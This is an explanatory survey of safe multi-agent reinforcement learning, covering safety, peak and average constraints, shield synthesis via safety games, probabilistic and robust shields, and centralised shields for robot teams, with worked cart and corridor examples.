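# Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning: shielding and CMIX

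## Teams of learning agents and three kinds of constraint

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Its applications include traffic management, robot control and autonomous driving, where a bad trial can wreck a machine or hurt someone. Safe MARL is the study of how to keep such a team within limits. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) compute in advance which actions keep the team safe and block the rest. In *CMIX*, Liu, Geng and colleagues instead train a cooperative team to respect its limits.

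In a simple example, two warehouse robots stand on opposite sides of a doorway one cell wide. Each has to reach the far side quickly, they must never collide, and their average energy use is capped. Nobody programs their routes, so the robots have to find them by trial and error.

### What one robot learns

The *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next, which here means the positions of both robots. At each time step a robot picks an *action*: stay, up, down, left or right. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that scores the step. The grid worlds of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues give −1 for an ordinary move, −30 for hitting the other robot and 100 for reaching the target, and the doorway example can use the same numbers. A *policy* is the rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action. *A Modular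 Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes learning as a loop in which the agent observes, acts, collects the reward and adjusts its policy.

The robot tries to maximize its *return*, the sum of all its rewards with later ones counting for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.9 and the robot needs four steps to get through, its return is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 72.9 = 70.19. If it waits one step before setting off, the return drops to 62.17.

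Those two figures are *action-values*. Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The robot does not know these values at the start and has to estimate them. In Q-learning, one of the standard methods in Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, each step nudges the old estimate towards what the step revealed:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

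Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets the size of the update.

A robot that always took the action with the highest current estimate might never find a better one, so it also needs *exploration*. In the simplest method, ε-greedy, the robot takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one at random. With ε = 0.05 and five actions, every action has at least a 1% chance of being chosen at each step, including the one that drives the robot into its partner.

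### What changes when both robots learn

A *Markov game* is the usual model for several agents. It consists of a finite set of agents, a set S of states, a set A^i of actions for each agent i, a function P that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R^i for each agent, and the discount factor γ. Both P and R^i depend on the *joint action*, the tuple of actions that all agents take at one time step. For example, whether the left-hand robot collides when it enters the doorway depends on what the right-hand robot does in the same step.

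The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two robots with five actions each have 5 × 5 = 25 joint actions, four have 625, and ten have 9,765,625. Joint positions grow the same way. If each robot can stand in any of 20 cells, two robots have 400 arrangements and four have 160,000, counting those in which they overlap. Any method that must examine every joint action in every joint state becomes impractical beyond a handful of agents.

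The other difficulty is that each robot is part of the other's environment and keeps changing. If the right-hand robot always gives way, driving in is worth 70.19 to the left-hand robot. Suppose the right-hand robot then learns to drive in half the time. If a collision carries a penalty of 30 and (to keep the sum short) ends the run, driving in is now worth 0.5 × 70.19 + 0.5 × (−30), or about 20.10. The value of the left-hand robot's action has fallen by about 50, although its own policy is the same. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states the general point that an agent's expected return can shift because the others update their policies, even while its own policy stays fixed.

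This is called *non-stationarity*. Convergence proofs for single-agent methods such as Q-learning assume that the probabilities of each outcome, given the same action in the same state, don't change over time. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents that ignore the problem and learn independently may fail to converge, although in practice they sometimes do well enough.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use a version of the Markov game in which every agent observes the whole state, but a robot with one forward camera sees only part of it. The standard model for cooperative teams with such partial views is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP, which Amato (2024) defines in full in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*. A Dec-POMDP keeps the Markov game's agents, states, joint actions, transition probabilities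 and discount factor, but has one reward R(s,a) for the whole team, where a is now the joint action. It also adds a set of possible observations for each agent and a function that gives the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action.

In a Dec-POMDP, a robot's policy maps its own history of actions and observations to an action, because its current observation may not give it enough information. For example, a robot should remember that its partner has just gone behind a shelf. But the number of possible policies grows rapidly with the length of the history. With five actions, two possible observations and three steps, an agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 observation histories, so it has 5^7 = 78,125 deterministic policies, and a pair of agents has about 6.1 billion combinations. In the worst case, finding the best joint policy takes essentially doubly exponential time.

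Many methods make learning somewhat easier through *centralised training with decentralised execution* (CTDE), in which agents train with full information but act only on their own observations. During training, the program may use both robots' positions and actions and the true state of the room. On the warehouse floor, each robot has only its own sensors. Agent i draws its action from a policy that depends on its own observation o_i, written a_i ~ π_i(· | o_i), or on its own history if it has memory. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks CTDE as the dominant approach to cooperative MARL. Amato notes that, to his knowledge, nobody has ever defined CTDE formally, and he counts any method that uses information in training which the agents will lack later. CMIX is a CTDE method that extends another, QMIX.

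### Specifications, peaks and averages

So far, only a reward of −30 discourages collisions, and a robot may rationally risk one if the other reward it could earn is large enough. A constraint rules out any policy that violates it, however much reward the policy earns. There are three kinds of constraint to distinguish.

A *safety specification* is a rule that something bad must never happen, and it applies to whole histories. It is usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The doorway rule is written □¬collision, meaning "always, no collision". Any breach of a safety rule shows up after finitely many steps, and nothing later can repair it. "The robot eventually arrives" is not a safety rule, because however long the robot has taken, it might still arrive. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding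 for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) states that a policy satisfies the specification only if every history it can produce does, which rules out even a one-in-a-million chance of collision.

A *peak constraint* is a limit that must hold at every time step:

c(s,a) ≥ 0 at every t

where s and a are the state and joint action of that step. Suppose the left-hand robot's motor overheats if it draws more than 3 units of energy in one step. With e for the energy drawn, the constraint is c = 3 − e. The peak constraints that Liu and colleagues test are of this type: cells with traps that no agent may enter, and a ceiling on the delay of each vehicle's data link.

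An *average constraint* limits the expected discounted sum of a quantity over a whole run:

E[Σ γ^t r_k] ≥ 0

Here r_k is a second signal alongside the reward, and k numbers the constraints. For an allowance of 1 unit of energy per step, r_k = 1 − e. The left-hand side is the *margin*, and the policy violates the constraint when the margin is negative. Over an endless run, the weights γ^t add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the inequality requires a weighted average of e to be at most 1, with early steps weighted more than late ones.

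If the robot sprints through the doorway, it draws 5 units in its first step and 0.5 in every step after that. With γ = 0.9, the margin is (1 − 5) + 0.5 × 9 = 0.5, so the average constraint holds. But the motor overheats at the first step, where the peak constraint is violated because 3 − 5 = −2. If the robot delays the same sprint by five steps, the margin rises to about 2.34, because discounting gives the later burst less weight.

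Because the constraint applies to an expectation, it can also hold when individual runs exceed the limit. If half the runs finish with a margin of 2 and the other half with −1, the average margin is 0.5, so the constraint holds even though half the runs exceed the limit. This is probably fine for an energy bill, but for collisions an average constraint is acceptable only if the allowance is exactly zero. An expected sum of non-negative terms can be zero only if each term is zero with probability 1, so the constraint then applies to every step.

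A ban on collisions is easy to write as a peak constraint, but rules about the order of events are harder. One such rule is that no robot may enter the doorway until a clearance signal has sounded. LTL expresses this with the operator "weak until", which requires one condition to hold until another occurs, or forever if it never occurs. Suppose the signal is a single beep and the state records only the robots' positions. A robot at the doorway is then in the same state before and after the beep. Because c(s,a) has only one value for "enter" in that state, it either forbids entry after the beep or allows entry before it.

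The remedy is to add the missing history to the state. One extra bit m, which starts at 0 and flips to 1 at the beep, is enough. Then c = −1 for "enter" when m = 0, and c = 1 otherwise. Adalat and colleagues do this systematically by compiling each LTL safety rule into a small machine that reads events as they occur and enters a bad state exactly when the rule can no longer be satisfied.

The same trick works for limits on totals. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows that a cap on a discounted sum of non-negative costs becomes a per-step limit once the state includes the remaining budget η. Each step must cost no more than η, and afterwards η becomes (η − cost)/γ. The robot's allowance of 1 unit per step is equivalent to a starting budget of 10. The sprint costs 5 and leaves 5/0.9, or about 5.56, which is enough for later steps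 that cost 0.5 each. The new limit still allows the sprint because it enforces only the total and does not protect the motor.

The boundary between the three kinds of constraint depends partly on what the designer chooses to store in the state. An action can satisfy a per-step limit now but lead to a state from which every later action breaks it, as when a robot picks up too much speed to stop before a wall.

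### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

Wachi and colleagues sort methods by when the constraint has to hold. Some methods try to guarantee safety throughout training, and these typically use per-step constraints. Others aim for a policy that is safe once learning has converged, and these usually use cumulative constraints. This pairing makes sense because, given a suitable model, one can check a per-step limit before the robot moves, whereas one estimates an expected total from many completed runs, some of which may have been unsafe.

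Shielding is meant to keep agents safe from the first trial, including during exploration, so ElSayed-Aly and colleagues count collisions both during and after training. They also report that raising the collision penalty did not reliably prevent collisions. Liu and colleagues plot violations over the course of training but base their claims on the values after convergence. Even after convergence, a low count in an experiment does not prove that the agents will always satisfy the constraints. *Lagrangian* methods, which add adjustable penalties for violations, are the traditional way to train under constraints, but according to *ProSh* (2025) they give no formal guarantee during training or for the resulting policy.

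Mistakes during learning matter more when the robots learn on the warehouse floor or keep exploring after delivery, because the collisions are then real. In a simulator, even a thousand collisions use up only computing time, so only the finished policy's behaviour matters.

Before learning starts, shielding needs a safety specification and an *abstraction* of the environment, which is a simplified model that keeps only what matters for safety. CMIX needs no such model and treats the reward and constraint functions as unknown, but it assumes that their numerical values are available at every training step.

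## How a shield computes its verified safe set

Shielding began in hardware design. Engineers often cannot prove that a complex circuit obeys every critical rule, so Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, attached a small machine, the shield, to the circuit's output and proved that the two together obey the rules. Their running example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may contain timers, car sensors and elaborate optimisation, but the shield enforces only a few rules, such as that the two roads never have green at the same time. As long as the controller follows these rules, its output passes through unchanged.

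*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) extends shielding from circuits to learning agents. The shield is computed only from the safety specification and an abstraction of the environment, so the proof covers any learner, including a partly trained neural network. For one agent in a small environment, the computation is short enough to do on a sheet of paper.

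### From a rule to a game

An algorithm translates the specification from an LTL formula into a *safety automaton*, the kind of rule-checking machine that Adalat and colleagues use. The automaton reads an observation and an action at each step, and it enters its error state when the rule has been violated in a way that no later step can undo.

For "always, no collision", one ordinary state and one error state are enough. Rules with memory need more. In one of the grid worlds that Alshiekh and colleagues tested, a robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. With b for "the robot is on a bomb" and X for "at the next step", the rule is

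□¬(b ∧ X b ∧ X X b)

The automaton for this rule counts the consecutive steps the robot has spent on a bomb, using states 0, 1 and 2. A step off the bomb resets it to 0, and a third consecutive step on the bomb leads to the error state.

The abstraction is also an automaton. It reads the same observations and actions, but it describes what the environment can do, without rewards or probabilities. It may include events that never happen, but it must not omit any that can. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 flow out. The abstraction needs only those bounds, so it leaves out the heater's energy use, which the agent has to learn to minimise.

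The next step is to run both automata side by side. Each state of this *product* pairs a state of the rule with a state of the environment. For the water tank, which also has a rule that the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds, the product has 602 states.

The system and the environment play a *safety game* on the product. In each round, the environment picks an observation that the abstraction allows, and then the system picks an action. The system wins if the play never reaches a violation. A strategy that wins against an adversarial environment also works in a non-adversarial one, which is the usual case in practice. The game has no probabilities, so an unlikely outcome counts as much as a likely one.

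To solve the game, start with the set W₀ of all states that do not themselves violate the rule, and shrink it round by round:

W_{k+1} = { s in W_k : some action has all its possible outcomes in W_k }

Since the number of states is finite, the shrinking eventually stops, and the set W that remains is the *winning region*. Every state in W has at least one action that keeps the system in W, so the system can follow the rule forever. From any removed state, the environment can force a violation within finitely many steps.

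Bloem and colleagues note that standard algorithms solve a safety game in time proportional to the number of states plus the number of transitions. Both numbers grow exponentially with the number of agents.

### A cart in front of a wall

A cart has a position x from 0 to 5 and a speed v from 0 to 2. At each step it changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1, kept within 0 to 2, and then moves forward by the new speed. It crashes if x exceeds 5. The rule is □¬crash (never crash), so the product has the same 18 states as the cart.

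W₀ contains all 18 states. The first round removes the states in which every action leads to a crash. The only one is (5,2), where even braking leads to a crash because it reduces the speed to 1 and the cart still moves to 6. From speed 1 or 0 the cart can always stop where it is, and from (4,2) it can brake to (5,1) and then stop. The second round removes nothing, so the winning region has 17 states.

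| State | Speed −1 | Speed 0 | Speed +1 | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | (3,1) | (4,2) | (4,2) | all |
| (3,1) | (3,0) | (4,1) | (5,2) | −1, 0 |
| (3,2) | (4,1) | (5,2) | (5,2) | −1 |
| (4,2) | (5,1) | crash | crash | −1 |
| (5,2) | crash | crash | crash | none |

The row for (3,2) shows why a shield has to look more than one step ahead. No action there causes an immediate crash, so a one-step check would allow all three. But holding the speed leads to (5,2), where a crash has not yet happened but is unavoidable. The shield therefore permits only braking. Bloem and colleagues make the same point about circuits. The shield has to step in when the design is about to leave the winning region, because changing the output no longer helps once an error is inevitable.

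With a top speed of 3, the computation needs another round. The first round removes (5,2), (5,3) and (4,3). At (3,3), the cart's best option is to brake to (5,2), which the first round removed, so the second round removes (3,3). A cart at speed v needs at least v(v−1)/2 cells to stop, so it is safe exactly when x + v(v−1)/2 is at most 5.

So far, each action has had only one possible outcome. If the top speed is 2 again but the floor may be wet, a cart whose new speed is at least 1 may skid one cell further. Braking at (4,2) can then end at 5 or crash at 6, so (4,2) is excluded from the safe set, along with (5,2). Further back, at (1,1), the shield now forbids accelerating because a skid would carry the cart to (4,2).

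Once W is known, the shield is a simple machine. It keeps track of the current product state g, reads the observation l, and permits the actions

λ(g,l) = { a : δ(g,l,a) ∈ W }

where δ gives the next product state. In the water tank, this produces thresholds that nobody wrote into the specification. An open valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres can flow in, so the shield forbids opening it above a level of 93.

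Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks no more than it has to. For every blocked action, there is some environment, consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, in which the action creates a non-zero probability of a violation that no later choice could reduce to zero. This proof is relative to the abstraction, so a shield built for a wet floor can block actions that are safe on a dry one.

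### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A *preemptive* shield comes before the learner and gives it a list of permitted actions, which at (3,2) contains only braking. A *post-posed* shield comes after the learner and replaces any unsafe action it proposes. If the learner proposes to hold its speed at (3,2), the shield sends the brake command instead.

Both placements use the same winning region and are equally safe, but they place different requirements on the learning algorithm. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, note that a preemptive shield needs an algorithm that can choose from a list of allowed actions that changes from step to step. A post-posed shield works even with a finished policy designed without shielding in mind, but it needs a rule for replacing unsafe actions. Pranger and Könighofer leave this rule to the user, who might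 choose a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action with the highest action-value. Alshiekh and colleagues have the learner rank several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. Choosing a replacement is harder with several agents, because whether one agent's action is safe can depend on what the others do.

Correction also raises the question of which action estimates the learner should update. Suppose the learner at (3,2) proposes to hold its speed, the shield brakes, and the cart arrives at (4,1) with a reward of −1. The learner should update its estimate for braking, because that was the action taken. It is less clear what it should do with its estimate for holding.

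One option is to assign the proposal an artificial negative reward, which trains the learner to avoid holding without ever crashing. The other is to give the proposal the reward that braking earned. The estimates for holding and braking then approach the same value, so the learner isn't trained to prefer either. This is harmless while the shield is on, since both proposals end in braking. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in either case, because even a negative reward does not guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions.

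Penalties can also lower performance. In a 15 × 9 grid where another agent circles the centre, only a learner that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the optimal path. The shielded learners that received penalties or ranked only one action settled on a worse path. In a smaller grid with bombs, however, a learner that ranked three actions and received penalties reached the maximum reward, so the experiments don't establish a general rule. No shielded learner broke a safety rule in either grid. Computing the shields took 2 seconds or less, but the abstractions of both grids were exact, which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

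Alshiekh and colleagues argue that any algorithm that converges on ordinary *Markov decision processes* (MDPs), which are Markov games with a single agent, also converges with a shield. This is because the shield and the environment together form another MDP, whose states include the shield's state. For the argument to hold, the learner must observe the shield's state, unless the rule and the abstraction are so simple that the environment's state already determines it. If the shield replaces actions at random, the probabilities it uses must also stay fixed over time. Under these conditions, the learner converges to the best policy that the shield allows, which may be worse than the best safe policy if the abstraction is too cautious. The argument doesn't carry over to several agents that learn at once, because of non-stationarity.

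Removing a shield after training can leave an agent less safe than one that never had a shield. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a deep Q-learning agent in a two-player version of Snake. Shielded agents performed better during training in every setting, but in most experiments their final policies, run without the shield, were less safe than those of agents trained without one. This is easy to understand when the shield only blocks actions, because the learner never tries a blocked action and so never sees its bad result. If all value estimates start at 0 and every step gives a reward of −1, an action the learner has never taken can look better than all those it has. The paper therefore also tested shields that gave the learner a negative reward for each blocked action. The final policies were still mostly less safe,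 which is harder to explain.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) reports a better outcome when the shield is phased out gradually. The agents learned to imitate the shield and stayed safe after the researchers disabled it. The two studies used different games and removed the shield in different ways, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from the gradual phase-out. Safety is no longer proven once the shield is removed, and Carr and colleagues suggest the approach for cases where a violation is unfortunate but not critical.

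### Four premises

If the abstraction covers every real transition, the run starts in the winning region W, the shield's observations are correct, and every action passes through the shield, then the run never violates the specification, during or after training, whatever the learner does. This follows by induction, because in every state in W the shield permits at least one action, and every permitted action leads back into W. The cart example shows what happens when one of these conditions fails.

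Suppose a cart uses the shield computed for a dry floor on a wet one. At (4,2) the shield permits only braking, so the cart brakes, skids to 6 and crashes. The learner made no error and the shield worked as designed, but the abstraction left out this transition.

Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won for the system as soon as the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. The construction can merge all such situations into a single "paradise state", which the game never leaves. Suppose the cart brakes at (2,2) and skids harmlessly to (4,1), although the abstraction predicted (3,1). From then on, a shield built this way permits every action. A designer would be wise to trigger an emergency stop instead, but no theorem covers the system's behavior after the skid.

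If the run starts at (5,2), the shield cannot prevent a crash, because all three actions lead to one. In a simulator, the designer picks the starting state and can easily check that it is safe. This is harder for a machine that somebody switches on in the middle of a busy floor.

Now suppose a faulty sensor reports x = 2 when the cart is really at (3,2). The shield then uses the state (2,2), where it permits holding the speed, and the cart moves to (5,2). In Pranger and Könighofer's tool, the user writes a function that converts each observation into a state of the abstract model, and a mistake in that function has the same effect as a faulty sensor.

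The last premise fails if a command reaches the motor by another route or arrives late. If the shield tells the cart at (3,2) to brake while the motor is still carrying out the previous command to hold its speed, the cart ends up in (5,2) anyway.

Making the abstraction more cautious can address worries about the first premise, but too much caution can leave no safe states. If the abstraction allows the cart to skid even when it is standing still, the environment can push it forward by one cell per step until it hits the wall. The computation then removes the states nearest the wall first and works its way back until none are left, so there is no shield. To get one, the designer has to accept some risk or learn more about the floor.

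### Accepting some risk

A *probabilistic shield* permits an action if the risk of a violation is low enough. If the cart skids with probability 0.1 whenever its new speed is at least 1, then braking at (4,2) leads to a crash with probability 0.1, and the other two actions lead to a crash with certainty. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 would permit none of the three. The shield of Pranger and Könighofer then falls back on braking, the action with the lowest risk. Könighofer and colleagues set the threshold relative to the lowest risk available in the state, so at least one action is always permitted. Both rules leave the cart with an action to take, but neither keeps the risk at (4,2) below 0.05.

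Könighofer and colleagues also avoid working through every state in advance. Their shield computes the risks while the agent is on its way to its next decision, and only for states it could soon reach. It considers violations within the next k steps, so it can miss a crash if k is too small. On a dry floor with k = 1, holding the speed at (3,2) looks safe because the crash comes one step later. With k = 2, the shield finds the crash and blocks the action. They recommend making k larger than the distance between two decisions. They can't promise that each computation finishes in time, so their method suits agents that can wait, unlike a cart at speed 2.

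A threshold for each decision does not limit the risk of the whole run. If a learner takes a 1% risk at each of 100 decisions, and the risks are independent, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a budget. The designer sets a limit p on the probability that the specification is ever violated. The shield stores how much of p is left and permits a choice only if the expected budget afterwards, counting a violation as 1, is no larger than the current budget. Suppose p = 0.1 and a shortcut carries a 2% risk each time. After one use, the remaining budget y has to satisfy 0.02 × 1 + 0.98y ≤ 0.1, so y is at most about 0.082. The cart can take the shortcut five times, since the total risk is then 1 − 0.98^5, or about 0.096. A sixth time would raise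 the total to about 0.114, so the shield doesn't let the cart take the shortcut with probability 1. It could still allow a random choice that takes the shortcut only some of the time, because it restricts the probabilities of actions, not just single actions.

Another objection to probabilistic shields is that they require transition probabilities, which are usually unknown, whereas a worst-case shield requires only the set of possible transitions. Estimating the probabilities from data can miss rare events. If the cart brakes 20 times without skidding, the estimated probability of a skid is 0, and a shield that relies on this estimate ignores skids.

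Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate each probability with an interval instead of a single number. After 20 trials without a skid, a 95% interval of the type they use runs from 0 to about 0.17. After 20,000 such trials, its upper end falls to about 0.0002. These intervals produce a *robust MDP*, in which each action has a set of possible outcome probabilities, and the shield assumes the worst of them.

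Every policy the shield allows provably keeps the risk within p, provided that the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. The guarantee therefore has the same confidence level as the intervals. At 95% confidence, there is a chance of up to 5% that the data were misleading and the risk bound p does not hold. The shield also provably loses little reward compared with the best safe policy, and this loss shrinks as the intervals tighten. The reward result further assumes that the history of the abstract model determines the history of the real one.

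The experiments used two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pacman game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the required level of safety throughout. Shields that used single estimates often yielded high rewards but frequently fell short of that level with few or moderate numbers of samples. With few samples, the robust shields yielded lower rewards, and in one Pacman variant the intervals were at first so wide that no shield existed.

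Each measurement of safety used only 15 episodes, averaged over three random seeds. That is enough to show that the single-estimate shields fail, but too few to reliably distinguish a policy that is safe 95% of the time from one that is safe 99% of the time. For the robust shields, the proof is therefore better evidence than the experiments. The method also needs samples of every action in every state, including dangerous ones. The dangerous samples have to come from a simulator or from past accidents, and a simulator must be accurate for the guarantee to hold on the real machine.

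### When the agent cannot see the whole state

The premise about observations fails less severely when a sensor is accurate but incomplete. The shield can then track the *belief support*, which is the set of all states that fit the observations and actions so far. This requires the list of possible transitions but no probabilities. An action is safe if every belief support it can lead to is winning.

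Suppose the cart's sensor gives the same reading at positions 2 and 3, and the belief support is {(2,2), (3,2)}. Holding the speed leads to {(4,2), (5,2)}, which contains a doomed state. So the shield permits only braking, even if the cart is actually at (2,2), where every action is safe.

A set of states can be losing even if each state in it is winning on its own. Suppose a robot must turn left or right at a fork and cannot see which side has a pit. One turn is safe in each case, but no single turn is safe in both, so the pair of states is losing. The computation therefore has to run over sets of states. There are 2^n − 1 non-empty sets of n states, or 262,143 for the cart's 18 states.

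Carr and colleagues (2022) worked out how far the model may differ from reality. If the agent only has to avoid bad states, the model may contain transitions that don't exist, as long as it contains all the real ones. If the agent also has to reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the real transitions. Otherwise, a nonexistent transition might be the only way from some state to the goal, and the shield would let the agent enter that state even though it couldn't reach the goal from there. Even with the right model, the agent is only certain to reach the goal if it keeps trying every permitted action, and there is no limit on how long this may take.

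*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) deals with the number of sets by splitting the model into overlapping parts and computing a shield for each. The agent may take an action only if every part that could contain its current state permits it. In a 10 × 10 maze with traps and noisy movement, this cut the computation time from 598 seconds to 55. In a 20 × 20 maze, the split version took 1,605 seconds, while the ordinary method had not finished after 100,000. Splitting was slightly slower for the smallest maze.

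They claim that their method handles environments a hundred times larger than earlier ones, but their timings support a factor of about five. The largest model that the ordinary method completed had 10,368 states, and the largest model of known size that the split method completed had 49,235. One model was too large for the ordinary method to count its states, so the true factor may be higher.

Across the tests, agents without a shield committed an average of 3,153 violations during training and another 1,023 afterwards. Agents with either type of shield committed none. After training, 95% of the shielded runs succeeded, compared with 40% of the unshielded ones. During training, 75% of runs with split shields succeeded, compared with 90% with the ordinary shield.

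Their theorem for avoiding bad states guarantees that no sequence of permitted actions reaches one, but not that a permitted action always exists. Suppose the cart's track is split into one part with positions 0 to 3 and another with positions 4 and 5, each with its own shield. The first shield treats any state beyond its part's border as safe unless that state is itself a crash. It therefore permits holding the speed at (3,2), which takes the cart to (5,2). There the second shield permits nothing, but the cart still has to move. The theorem still holds, because no permitted action caused the crash. To prevent this, the first shield would have to treat every border state outside the second part's winning region as unsafe.

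## One shield for the whole team

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues extend shielding to several agents by treating the team as a single player whose move is the joint action. Their *centralised shield* is post-posed, like the one that corrected the cart's commands, but it checks all the agents' proposed actions together.

The inputs and the computation of the winning region W are the same as for one agent, except that the abstraction uses the joint action and an observation that summarises the joint state, such as the distance between two robots. The abstraction can be coarse. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that low-resolution satellite images could be enough to build one for a team of search-and-rescue robots, although a planning algorithm would need a complete model. The robots still have to learn the details of the terrain.

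During learning, every agent sends its proposed action to the shield before any of them acts. The shield passes the joint action on unchanged if it keeps the team in W, and otherwise replaces it with one that does. Each agent then receives the reward for the joint action the team carried out. The shield also gives a fixed penalty c to every agent whose action it changed, to teach the agents which proposals are unsafe.

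Two rules of *minimal interference* limit what the shield may change. It corrects a joint action only if that action is unsafe, and the correction changes the actions of as few agents as possible. The first rule also applies to single-agent shields, while the second is specific to teams. For a single agent, Alshiekh and colleagues let the shield substitute any safe action, as long as the choice is fixed in advance. Bloem and colleagues had asked more generally that small violations lead to small deviations, and they let the designer define the size of a deviation. One possible definition is the number of agents whose actions change.

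### Two robots in a corridor

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues illustrate the method with a corridor of six cells, numbered from left to right, with a blue robot in cell 3 and an orange robot in cell 4. Each robot can move left, move right or stay. A robot receives a reward of 10 for reaching cell 1 or cell 6 and a penalty of 1 for a collision. The shield observes only the distance d, which is blue's cell number minus orange's, so d = −1 when blue is directly to the left of orange.

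With blue's action written first, the specification is that none of the following may ever occur:

- d = 0
- d = −1 together with (stay, left), (right, left) or (right, stay)
- d = 1 together with (stay, right), (left, right) or (left, stay)

The last line is the mirror image of the second. Away from the walls, the nine joint actions at d = −1 have these results:

| | Orange left | Orange stays | Orange right |
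|---|---|---|---|
| Blue left | d = −1, safe | d = −2, safe | d = −3, safe |
| Blue stays | collision | d = −1, safe | d = −2, safe |
| Blue right | swap, unsafe | collision | d = −1, safe |

Six of the nine joint actions are safe. The specification has to mention actions because the robots can swap places. If blue moves right while orange moves left, the distance jumps from −1 to 1 without passing through 0, so a rule that banned only d = 0 would let the robots drive through each other. The other two unsafe joint actions lead to d = 0, so the shield would block them even if the specification did not list them.

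With one empty cell between the robots, d is −2 and eight of the nine joint actions are safe. The unsafe one is (right, left), which sends both robots into the empty cell. The specification lists no forbidden actions for this distance, but the shield blocks (right, left) because it would make d = 0. At any greater distance, all nine joint actions are safe.

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes an early multi-agent shield that does not look ahead in this way. The designer specifies the valid actions directly, and the shield overrides any others without reasoning about how the environment changes. Given only the action pairs listed above, such a shield would allow (right, left) at d = −2, and the robots would collide.

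A centralised shield can allow every safe joint action, including those that are safe only because the agents move together. In the corridor, blue can move right into orange's cell if orange moves right in the same step. Adalat and colleagues point out that a central shield can therefore preserve the best coordinated behaviour. In their experiments, they use a centrally controlled team with a shield as an upper-end baseline for reward, although the setting they study has each agent acting alone.

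### Which robot has to change

Suppose the robots are next to each other and propose (right, left). If the shield changes only blue's action, it can't choose "stay", because orange would drive into blue. It has to send blue left, which gives (left, left). If it changes only orange's action, the same reasoning gives (right, right). Stopping both robots would also be safe, but it changes two actions instead of one, so the fewest-changes rule excludes it.

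That leaves a tie between (left, left) and (right, right), and the shield's choice determines which robot is penalized. If the shield always chooses (left, left) and the penalty is −1, blue loses 100 points over a hundred such encounters and orange loses none, although both contributed equally to the danger. Blue learns not to propose "right" when orange is next to it, but orange gets no such signal about "left". If the shield instead chose at random with equal probability, each robot would lose 50 points on average, and both would get a signal to change.

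ElSayed-Aly and colleagues do not give a rule for breaking ties between corrections that change equally few actions. In their example, the robots propose (stay, left), the shield substitutes (stay, stay), and orange receives a penalty of −1. This seems fair, since orange was about to drive into a stationary robot. But two other corrections also change only one action, so the fewest-changes rule allows them equally. One, (stay, right), would also penalise orange. The other, (left, left), would move blue out of the way and penalise it for standing still.

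Counting the corrected agents also ignores how large each correction is. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) lists this as a drawback of minimal interference in general, which treats every intervention as equally important, and suggests giving each one a numerical penalty. Suppose stopping a robot has a penalty of 1 and reversing its direction has a penalty of 3. For the proposal (right, left), stopping both robots then has a total penalty of 2, while (left, left) and (right, right) have a penalty of 3 each. The shield would now stop both robots, the correction that the fewest-changes rule excluded. This is probably the better choice for heavy warehouse robots.

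### Why the team stays safe

Correctness follows by the same induction as for one agent, with joint actions in place of single ones. The shield keeps the team in W, so the joint actions the team carries out never take the rule automaton to its error state.

The shield keeps the agents safe even if they use different algorithms, change their policies at every step or try to crash into each other, so non-stationarity has no effect on safety. It can still affect how well the agents learn. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues rely on experiments rather than a full theoretical analysis of convergence.

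The four premises of single-agent shielding still apply, but two are harder to meet with a team. The shield needs the joint state and every agent's proposed action before any agent moves. If orange's message arrives late, the shield cannot determine whether blue may move right. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes these as strong assumptions about communication and full observability.

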